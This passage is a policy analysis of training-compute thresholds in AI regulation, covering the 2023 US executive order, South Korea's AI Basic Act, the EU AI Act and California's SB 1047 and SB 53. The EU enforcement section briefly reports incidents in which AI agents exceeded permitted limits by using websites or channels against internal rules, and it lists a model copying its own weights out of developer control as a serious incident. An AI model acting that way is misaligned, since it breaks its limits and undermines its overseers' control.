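Press coverage often confused the two thresholds. CIO Dive and a 2024 Associated Press story published by KSL, *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, both gave the model threshold as 10^26 operations per second, a speed that would require 50 billion H100s.

### Why 10^26

Officials chose the number by looking at existing models. A senior administration official told reporters that, on the official's understanding, it "will not catch any system currently on the market" and was meant for the next generation. Scharre, who attended a briefing, gave Henshall the same account. The research organisation Epoch estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had taken about a fifth of the threshold amount of compute. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called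 the figure an arbitrary short-term fix. It was arbitrary in that neither the official's account nor Scharre's includes evidence that danger begins at 10^26, but officials deliberately set it above the compute used for GPT-4.

The forecast about the next generation was reasonable, because with training compute growing about fourfold a year, a fivefold increase takes about 14 months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates that two publicly available models had passed 10^26 by April 2025.

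Setting the threshold above every existing model has practical advantages. No company has to report on a product it already sells, and the government has time to hire people who can understand the reports. The threshold also doesn't affect small developers, because renting the chips for a 10^26 run costs about $70 million, according to estimates by Clark and by Heim and Koessler. Clark adds 50% to allow for bugs and failed attempts.

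But no models above such a threshold exist yet to be tested, so it has to rest on a guess about them and on some confidence in the models below it. California state senator Scott Wiener, whose 2024 bill used the same number, defended it by saying that the models already released had been tested for highly hazardous capabilities. That was a fair argument about those models, but it is much weaker for a later model that stays under 10^26 and gets more capability out of each operation. Kaushik, another of Henshall's interviewees, pointed out that the threshold also gives developers a reason to build such models, particularly if they fear that reporting will expose trade secrets.

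The Associated Press story also reports sharp disagreement over the threshold. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if a cure for cancer needed a model of 10^26 operations. The order would have required the model's developer to file reports, so his objection is much stronger against a ban than against this rule. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute accepted that thresholds do not capture exactly what regulators want, but called this a poor reason to do nothing. Sara Hooker argued that compute is too uncertain a guide to risk. Her criticism is hard to answer if the threshold is meant to mark where danger starts, but has less force if the purpose is only to learn what the largest developers are doing.

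A fixed threshold that covers no models at first will cover many later. To forecast how many, Kumar and Manning projected the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They then divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They estimated that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a middle estimate of 81, and that each year would add more than the last. These figures depend on a database that includes only notable models and on spending trends that could change. Even the low estimate would give officials far more reports to read than in 2023.

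Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their middle forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year, which makes the rule easier to staff. But the rule works well only if the danger comes from being ahead of other models. If a certain level of ability is dangerous in itself, a moving threshold eventually stops covering new models that have it.

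### A separate threshold for biology

The order set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the letters of DNA or the amino acids in proteins. The order includes no reason for the lower figure. A plausible reason is that a biological model uses no compute to learn English or programming, so a far smaller training run might give it a specialised skill that someone could use to design a pathogen.

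At Clark's prices, a run of 10^23 operations costs about $70,000 in chip rental. A cluster at the reporting threshold could finish it in 17 minutes at full speed. Cost therefore did not keep universities and small companies out of this rule the way it kept them out of the general one.

At least three biological models had passed 10^23 operations by early 2025, based on their developers' published figures. The Chinese company BioMap and its academic partners trained xTrimoPGLM, a protein model with 100 billion parameters, on about a trillion tokens, which is 6 × 10^23 operations by the 6ND formula. EvolutionaryScale, an American start-up, reported 1.07 × 10^24 for its protein model ESM3. The Arc Institute, a Californian non-profit, released Evo 2 a month after the order ended. It trained the largest version, with 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which took about 2.2 ×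 10^24 operations.

Their known abilities are scientifically impressive but do not include designing weapons. EvolutionaryScale used ESM3 to create a fluorescent protein that shares only 58 percent of its sequence with the nearest known one. Evo 2 can help predict whether a mutation in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, is harmful. As a precaution, the Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from Evo 2's training data, so it models those viruses poorly. Adding them back could change the risk considerably with almost no change in the operation count.

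These models show why one compute scale can't rank all kinds of AI by risk. Llama 3's largest version took about 17 times as much compute as Evo 2, yet by the order's numbers a model like Evo 2 was reportable and Llama 3 was not. The order sorted models by type first, then by compute within each type. That is sensible, but it makes the boundary between types important, and the order defined that boundary with the word "primarily". Suppose a developer trains a general model with 5 × 10^25 operations and spends a tenth of them on biological sequences. That tenth is more than twice Evo 2's entire training compute, yet the model would not be reportable under either threshold.

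It is also unclear how well the biology threshold fitted the rest of the order. The reporting duty covered dual-use foundation models, which the order defined as trained on broad data and applicable across a wide range of contexts. A model trained only on protein data arguably meets neither condition, but the interim rule applied to "any model" above the compute thresholds.

### From reports to export controls

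In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule. The proposal kept the order's 10^26 threshold for models, required quarterly reports, and raised the network speed in the cluster definition from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

A week earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) had set out export controls on advanced chips and on the weights of certain closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. Kumar and Manning explain that this AI Diffusion Framework also used 10^26 to identify "controlled models". An administration official quoted by The Washington Times (2025) said the rule would restrict transfers of powerful models to countries under arms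 embargoes, such as Cuba, Iran and Russia, but not to allies such as Japan and South Korea.

The 2023 order required a developer that crossed 10^26 to send the government information, while the framework could restrict it from moving its model weights abroad. An error in the ranking would therefore have had more serious consequences under the framework, but the evidence for the threshold had not improved. The exemption for published weights also had little to do with how dangerous a model was. Export controls can do little about weights that anyone can download, but those weights are no safer than unpublished ones of equal ability.

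The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Several states have since put the 10^26 threshold into law, alongside criteria for company size. A federal order of June 2026 instead bases its criteria on tested capability.

### South Korea's version

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026. The Asia Business Daily reported that the decree's figure of 10^26 reflects a US national security memorandum, but Korea added two conditions to the compute threshold. According to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the safety duties apply only if a system's cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 operations, it is state of the art, and it could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. The International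 Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists similar criteria.

The extra conditions can only exempt systems from the law. They limit needless coverage fairly well, because an old model above 10^26 stops being state of the art as the frontier moves, and officials don't have to revise the number. But these duties still don't apply to a system below 10^26, however dangerous it proves to be.

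Developers of covered systems must assess risks throughout the system's life, using a group independent of their development and business teams, and update the assessment every quarter. They must report serious safety incidents to the science ministry within 24 hours. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model can take on the same duties. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* adds that a system can also count as "high-impact", and face a second set of rules, because it is used in an area such as health care.

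The safety duties may not apply to anyone yet. In September 2025 the ministry said that no model anywhere had reached 10^26, although the estimates Kumar and Manning cite had already put two above it in April. Developers often keep their compute figures secret, and the ministry may not have accepted outside estimates. According to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, the government still believed that no existing model met the criteria when the law took effect. By then, the reason could also have been that the largest models failed one of the other two conditions.

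Enforcement is also light. The government is allowing a grace period of at least a year, and after that it can fine a company only for ignoring an order to correct a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. By Clark's estimate, renting the chips for a single run of 10^26 operations costs more than 3,000 times as much.

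## The EU AI Act: a presumption of systemic risk at 10^25

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in its strictest class, and the company has to make the case for taking it out. Officials can also place a smaller model in that class, but they have to make the case for doing so. South Korea's extra conditions, by contrast, can only take models out of its safety rules.

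### A fixed number for a moving standard

The Act's strictest class is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes from a model's "high-impact capabilities" and is serious enough to affect the EU market, either through the model's wide reach or through its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", so a model qualifies by comparison with other models rather than by reaching a fixed level of ability. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects the bar to rise as models improve. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

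The European Commission's *Article 51* page mentions benchmarks and other technical tools for identifying which models meet the definition. The Commission can specify these tools through delegated acts, which change a law's technical details without a new law. So far, the article gives a number only for training compute. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

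The presumption was sensible when negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. The largest model of that year in the database used by Kumar and Manning was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so any model above the threshold had at least a fifth of the largest model's compute. The threshold has stayed the same while the largest training runs have grown, so passing it is now weaker evidence that a model is among the most advanced.

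### Notification and rebuttal

The duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects companies to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, because they have set aside the chips by then. The notice gives the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how the company arrived at it. A company whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking the model's compute, because later training also counts toward the total.

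Estimates may be wrong by up to 30 percent. A provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 could therefore have a model at 1.04 × 10^25 and no reason to notify anyone. This matters very little compared with the 41-fold gap in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found between developers.

When it notifies the Commission, a provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The usual argument would be that the model is not among the most advanced, and the provider must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. The Commission also considers how far the model is above the threshold and whether that much compute still indicates a leading model. A provider whose model has mediocre scores and used just over 10^25 operations in training has the best chance, which should improve as leading models use more compute.

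A provider can't use safeguards to support this argument. A model that could assist a serious cyberattack stays in the class even if its provider has trained it to refuse, and the refusals count only towards the provider's duty to reduce the risk. The duties apply until the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the argument. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

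Heim and Koessler consider the Act mostly consistent with their advice to use compute as an initial filter. That is fair in that a company above the EU threshold can ask to be released from the Act's full set of duties, but it must take them on first. The 2023 US order, by contrast, required companies above its threshold to send reports.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act sets out the criteria for designation. The blog post *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* gives a model's size, its benchmark results and how widely people use it across the EU as examples. The Commission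 can amend the criteria by delegated act.

Duties for a designated model start when the Commission informs its provider. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. But if a provider failed to notify the Commission that its model had crossed the threshold, its duties date back to the crossing, and the Commission can fine it.

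Designation lets the Commission cover models that the threshold misses, and neither the 2023 US order nor South Korea's safety duties had an equivalent. But nobody has to notify the Commission about a model below the threshold, so officials must find it themselves. They have less documentation to start from if the model is openly licensed, because the Act exempts developers of such models from preparing technical documentation for the authorities unless the model poses systemic risk. Anyone can download and test an openly licensed model, though, including members of the panel.

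### What the duties are

Together with a lower threshold from the Commission's guidelines, the Act works as a scale with three levels:

| Training compute | Usual status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^23 FLOP | Not a general-purpose model | None under this part of the Act |
| Above 10^23 and up to 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose model | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content |
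| Above 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose model with systemic risk | All of the above, plus notification, model evaluations, assessment and reduction of systemic risks, reports of serious incidents, and security for the model and the hardware it runs on |

Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, but providers of openly licensed models at the middle level are exempt from this and from most of the documentation requirements.

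According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), providers at the top level must address large-scale harms, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Providers must do this throughout the model's life, starting with the main pre-training run. Serious incidents include theft of a model's parameters and a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's control. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the authorities have assessed as adequate, or by using another method and explaining it. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

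These duties are much heavier than those in the US order, yet the EU threshold is ten times lower, so needless coverage is a greater burden. Companies can reduce some of this burden by rebutting the presumption, but only if they are willing to argue the case while already complying.

The 10^25 threshold is less effective than 10^26 at excluding small developers. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites an estimate that reaching 10^25 costs tens of millions of euros. In early 2024, Clark put the cost at about $10 million, including an allowance for failed attempts, and guessed that the French company Mistral had already passed the threshold. He predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected.

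### The lower threshold at 10^23

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks. A company can't easily check its model against this definition, and the European Commission decided it was not feasible to list the required abilities. Its guidelines instead use a rough test, under which a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

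A recital in the Act mentions models with at least a billion parameters, and the Commission chose 10^23 as the compute typically used to train a model of about that size on a lot of data. The Commission's own examples show that parameter count and training compute correspond only loosely. One unnamed model has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND formula. Another has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, or 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Overtraining puts the smaller model above the threshold, while the other, which is six times as large, falls below it.

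This threshold, too, is only a starting point. A model that can only transcribe speech, only play chess or only predict the weather is not a general-purpose model, even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train. In exceptional cases, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can count as one if it is broad enough.

The Commission's test for general-purpose models emphasizes language, so it can leave out biological models. Evo 2, the DNA model that would have been reportable under the US order, took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but it fails the test because it generates DNA sequences. Only general-purpose models can belong to the systemic-risk class, so neither more training compute nor designation would put Evo 2 in it unless the Commission decided that the model was general-purpose.

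### Which operations count

For the 10^25 threshold, the Act counts "cumulative" compute, and the European Commission asks providers to include, as a general rule, everything that contributes to a model's capabilities. All operations count equally regardless of number format, which avoids the ambiguity in the US definition of a computing cluster. The main cases are these:

| Counts towards the total | Does not count |
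|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and red-team tests |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training the other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training a larger "parent" model for distillation |
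| Earlier training of parameters that the developer uses as a starting point | Research experiments that only teach the staff something, and separate models that score outputs during training |

The exclusion of parent models matters most for the ranking. Suppose a company has a model the size of the largest Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training behind it. The company uses it to write a trillion tokens of private training text. Producing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so the text costs

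2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

The company then trains a model with 8 billion parameters on this text, which takes another 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The small model's cumulative total is about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the 10^25 threshold. If the company publishes the text, that total drops to 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, although the model's abilities are the same. For the 10^23 threshold, the guidelines count only the compute that directly updates the parameters, so the small model is below the threshold at 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP whether or not the company publishes the text.

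There are practical reasons for the exclusion. A developer who trains on another company's outputs may not know how much compute went into that company's model, and counting all of the parent model's compute would put every small distilled model in the top class. But the exclusion is hard to reconcile with the general rule, because the parent's training certainly contributes to what the small model can do. Reinforcement learning raises further counting problems because it mixes generating text with training on it.

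### A fine-tuned model, worked through

Many companies adapt someone else's model, and the Act does not specify when they become providers themselves. Under the European Commission's rule of thumb, a company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original is in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the full duties for it.

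Take a company that wants to adapt the largest Llama 3 model to legal work. Each training token costs 6 × 4.05 × 10^11, or 2.43 × 10^12 FLOP. The company trains the model further on 500 billion tokens of statutes and judgments:

(2.43 × 10^12) × (5 × 10^11) ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

At Clark's prices, this would cost about $840,000 in chip time and use more than twice the compute DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. That is 3.2 percent of the original model's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company does not become a provider. It would need to train on 5.2 trillion tokens to pass one third of the original compute, or about 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP.

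The answer could differ if Meta had kept its compute figure secret. A company that can't find out or estimate the original total uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model in the systemic-risk class, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which this company would reach by training on 1.4 trillion tokens.

The Commission made the rule relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute, and it did not want to discourage people from modifying small models. It concedes that few modifications currently use more than a third of the original model's training compute. But the rule is a weak measure of changed risk, because post-training can add a lot of ability for little compute. A modification could therefore change a model considerably and stay far below the limit.

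The rule also leaves a small gap near the main threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another trains it further with 2.9 × 10^24, the total is 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP. On a plain reading, neither company has to notify, because the first stayed below 10^25 and the second added less than a third of the original compute. A single company that did all the training would have to notify.

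### How many models are above the threshold

According to Kumar and Manning, Epoch counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, six of them released in the previous two months. The count relies partly on estimates, because many developers don't publish how much compute they used. It is also 18 months old, so the number is certainly higher now.

The number of models under the Act's duties is also different. Some of the 30 may not be on sale in the EU, and providers of models released there before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Kumar and Manning were unsure whether image and video generators would count as general-purpose models. In guidelines published three months later, the Commission said that they may count.

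To forecast the count, Kumar and Manning first estimated the growth in total compute available for AI. A detailed projection of chip supply and use gave 3.4-fold a year, and the training runs of 2017 to 2023 gave 6.3-fold. They weighted the lower estimate three times as heavily as the higher one, for an average of about 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that 40 percent of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

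The next step was to divide the training compute among models. In 2023 the models in their database used 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP altogether, and about 90 percent of that went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The pattern had been fairly stable since 2017, so they extended it. They let the largest model's share of each year's compute vary between about 5 and 50 percent, filled each size range with models until its compute ran out, and repeated the exercise 1,000 times. The table gives the middle forecast for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with the range that held 90 percent of the results:

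| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

If the forecast is right, about 70 models should be above the EU threshold now, in October 2026.

As a check, Kumar and Manning ran the method on 2020 to 2023, and the real counts all fell within its ranges. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but that seems too strong because they had tuned the method on those same years. The result for 2024 is more persuasive. The method estimated 23 models above 10^25 by the end of that year and Epoch found 24, although Kumar and Manning had given the method the size of that year's largest training run. Their database includes only notable models, so the middle figures are probably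 too low. The assumptions about growth and about the largest model's share add more uncertainty and account for most of the threefold spread in the 2028 range.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

Kumar and Manning's moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. In their middle forecasts, a threshold at about a third of the largest run would cover 6 to 8 new models a year, and one at about a thirtieth would cover 20 to 24. The fixed EU threshold would cover about 48 new models in 2028 alone.

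The two kinds of threshold also miss different models. A fixed threshold misses a growing number of efficient models as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP when the Act came into force in August 2024 will take about 1.2 × 10^23 in August 2028, barely enough for a model to count as general-purpose.

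A moving threshold misses all of those models and others. If the largest run reached 3 × 10^27 FLOP, a threshold at a tenth of that would exempt a new model trained with 10^26 FLOP, an amount only two models had exceeded by April 2025. Newer methods would probably make the new model better than either of those two. The threshold would also depend on one company's spending, so a single enormous run could release every competitor from the rules even if their models hadn't changed.

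A moving threshold therefore suits a law aimed at the newest models better than one aimed at a particular dangerous ability. The Act's wording fits a law aimed at the newest models, because it defines high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models. This also limits which models below 10^25 the Commission can designate, since it must find that their capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. In 2028, a small model as capable as the best of 2024 might not qualify, however dangerous its abilities, unless it had a very large number of users.

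### Whether the threshold will change

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, in response to developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It does not specify whether the threshold should go up or down. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but if the aim is to single out the leading models, growth in the largest training runs is a reason to raise it.

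A study for the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, leans towards raising the threshold. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing it regularly. They think compute is a poor way to track a particular level of ability over time, because algorithms keep improving. Their target is close to the number of models that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run's compute would cover in a year, and well below the 30 that Epoch had already counted.

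The same study warns that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened as developers rely more on synthetic data and on extra computation when a model answers. It recommends counting all compute that directly updates the parameters of a released model. Heim is one of its four authors, and a year earlier he and Koessler had wanted to count only pre-training compute. The four say they would probably have given different advice a year before, which supports their case for regular reviews.

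The study doesn't represent the Commission's position, and the Commission does not appear to have published a proposal to change the threshold. Article 51 still set it at 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Amendments to the Act took effect that day, but according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, they mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act, and did not suspend the duties for general-purpose models.

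### The first weeks of enforcement

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, test models, require changes, order a recall and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August.

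According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but they reportedly include developers of some of the most advanced models. The other, larger set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The duty to publish these summaries applies to all general-purpose models, so those requests did not depend on the 10^25 threshold.

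Pressure increased in September after incidents in which AI agents exceeded their permitted limits. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that some incidents involved OpenAI models that used websites or communication channels against internal rules. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that providers should get their advanced models under control and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. These early accounts describe questions and warnings, but no fines or recalls.

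The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what companies report about their models. The results would give it better evidence for designating a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk, or for lifting the presumption from one above it.

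## California, New York and Illinois: compute combined with company size

The EU applies its 10^25 threshold to providers of every size. Three American states also consider the company's revenue. California adopted this combination in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a bill based on compute and cost. New York and Illinois have since copied most of it.

### SB 1047 and the veto

California's SB 1047 (2024), state senator Scott Wiener's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the 2023 US executive order and added a cost test. It covered a model only if the computing power used to train it also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) traces the cost test to critics who expected computing to get cheaper and feared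 the bill would end up covering far more than the leading models.

The cost test would have been harder to meet. At the 2024 price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every 2.1 years, the same sum buys about 5.3 × 10^26 four years later, so the bill's effective compute threshold would have risen without amendment.

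From 2027 a state agency could have changed the bill's compute threshold, but the $100 million cost threshold would have changed only with inflation. The agency could therefore have narrowed the bill's coverage but could hardly have widened it. If researchers had found a way to train a dangerous model for less than $100 million, the bill wouldn't have covered that model, even if the agency had cut the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^24.

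SB 1047 had a separate rule for companies that fine-tuned a covered model. If a company used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, the result was a new covered model and the company took on a developer's duties for it. The EU guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of the original model's compute. If the original took 5 × 10^26 operations, a company could add about 1.7 × 10^26 under the EU rule before becoming a provider, more than five times what SB 1047 allowed. Below SB 1047's limit, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not pose unreasonable risks. This covered smaller modifications, which the EU rule mostly doesn't cover, but it made developers who publish their weights partly answerable for changes they couldn't supervise.

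Before training a model, a developer needed protection against theft, a way to shut the model down completely and a written safety protocol. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also had to hire an independent auditor every year.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, quotes his reasons. He wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using the model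 in a risky setting or with sensitive data.

Newsom objected that a compute threshold can miss dangerous models and needlessly cover others. He was right that size is a poor guide to danger, but the two problems need different remedies. To catch small, specialised models, a law needs tests of what models can do, or a lower threshold for certain types, like the executive order's for biology. To spare harmless uses of large models, it needs rules about use. The veto provided neither remedy and left large models unregulated too.

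### What the California report recommended

Newsom then asked three academic and policy leaders to convene a working group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It sorts thresholds into four kinds, based on the company (such as its number of employees), the cost of development, the model's measured abilities, or the model's effect on the world, such as how many businesses use it. Training compute counts as a development cost. The working group initially advises choosing whichever kind fits the rule's purpose. A law against misuse of a dangerous ability should use test results for that ability, and a law meant to protect start-ups can use company size.

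Practical problems complicate this advice. Test results come later than a compute estimate, and nobody can measure a model's effect on the world until people use it. A rule about handling training data is of little use if the developer learns only after release that it applied. People also have to agree on how to measure the quantity a threshold uses, and outsiders should be able to check the measurement. The report cites an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and many acted as though they weren't.

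The working group concluded that regulators should not use compute alone and that, "if used at all", it may work best as an easy-to-apply initial filter for whom to examine more closely. Tests of risk and evidence of downstream impact fit the purpose of safety rules better, but neither was ready. Nobody had settled which tests to trust, and the developer of an openly released model may not know who is using it. The report therefore only partly answers Newsom's objection, because a filter at 10^26 misses small, specialised models, and someone still has to test the models it selects.

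### SB 53's two tiers

Wiener's next bill, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), became law on 29 September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its owner.

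| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| When releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer | The same, plus summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety planning | None | Publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and review it every year |
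| Internal use of models | None | Send the state a summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | The same |
| Honesty | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The same, plus none about how it follows its framework |

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

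These duties are much lighter than SB 1047's. The state does not approve models or set a safety standard, and a large developer chooses its own capability thresholds and describes them in its framework. A developer is covered if it trains a model with enough compute, but it must tell the public about the model's dangers only if it also has enough revenue. A smaller frontier developer could publish a complete report without addressing whether its model can help someone make a weapon.

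According to the Assembly committee, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, and also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee says the tiers are meant to place stricter duties on companies with more resources. That is a good reason to vary the paperwork, but a company with little revenue can still have a dangerous model.

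SB 53 also has the weakness that Newsom criticised in SB 1047. A specialised model may not count as a foundation model, and a small one falls below the 10^26 threshold. The legislature acknowledged part of the problem when it wrote in the act's findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

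### Three hypothetical developers

The table below applies the definitions to three invented companies.

| Developer | Training compute | Revenue last year | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up with a single model | 2 × 10^26 | $80 million | Frontier developer |
| A retailer that trains its own model | 6 × 10^25 | $30 billion | Not covered |
| A software company that adapts an open model | 2 × 10^25, on top of another company's 9 × 10^25 | $900 million | Unclear |

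At 2024 prices, the start-up's training run costs about $140 million, more than its yearly revenue, so its investors are paying. It has to publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. If its revenue passes $500 million in March 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer in January 2028 and has to write a framework for a model it may have been selling for more than a year. If the retailer buys the start-up, the start-up probably becomes a large frontier developer at once, because the retailer becomes an affiliate and its $30 billion counts toward the threshold, even though the sale doesn't make the model more dangerous.

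The retailer, on its own, has no duties under SB 53. Its model took less than a third of the start-up's training compute, but developers differ so much in efficiency that the retailer's model could easily be more capable. The retailer's size makes no difference, because revenue matters only for companies that have passed 10^26 operations. Like South Korea's extra conditions, the revenue test can reduce a company's duties but cannot bring a company under the law.

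Whether the software company is a frontier developer under SB 53 depends on whether the original company's operations count toward its total. The adapted model is probably a frontier model, because the count for a model includes both the original run and later modifications, which together come to 1.1 × 10^26 operations. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the software company has used only 2 × 10^25 operations. If only its own operations count, the adapted model has no frontier developer. If the original company's operations count too, the software company is a large frontier developer with every duty in the act. Unlike SB 1047 and the EU guidelines, SB 53 sets no separate compute threshold for companies that modify another company's model.

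### What the definition leaves open

SB 53 explicitly counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, which settles one of the main disputes about training compute. Before the law passed, Ball and Ramakrishnan listed other questions that any compute threshold raises, most of which SB 53 does not resolve.

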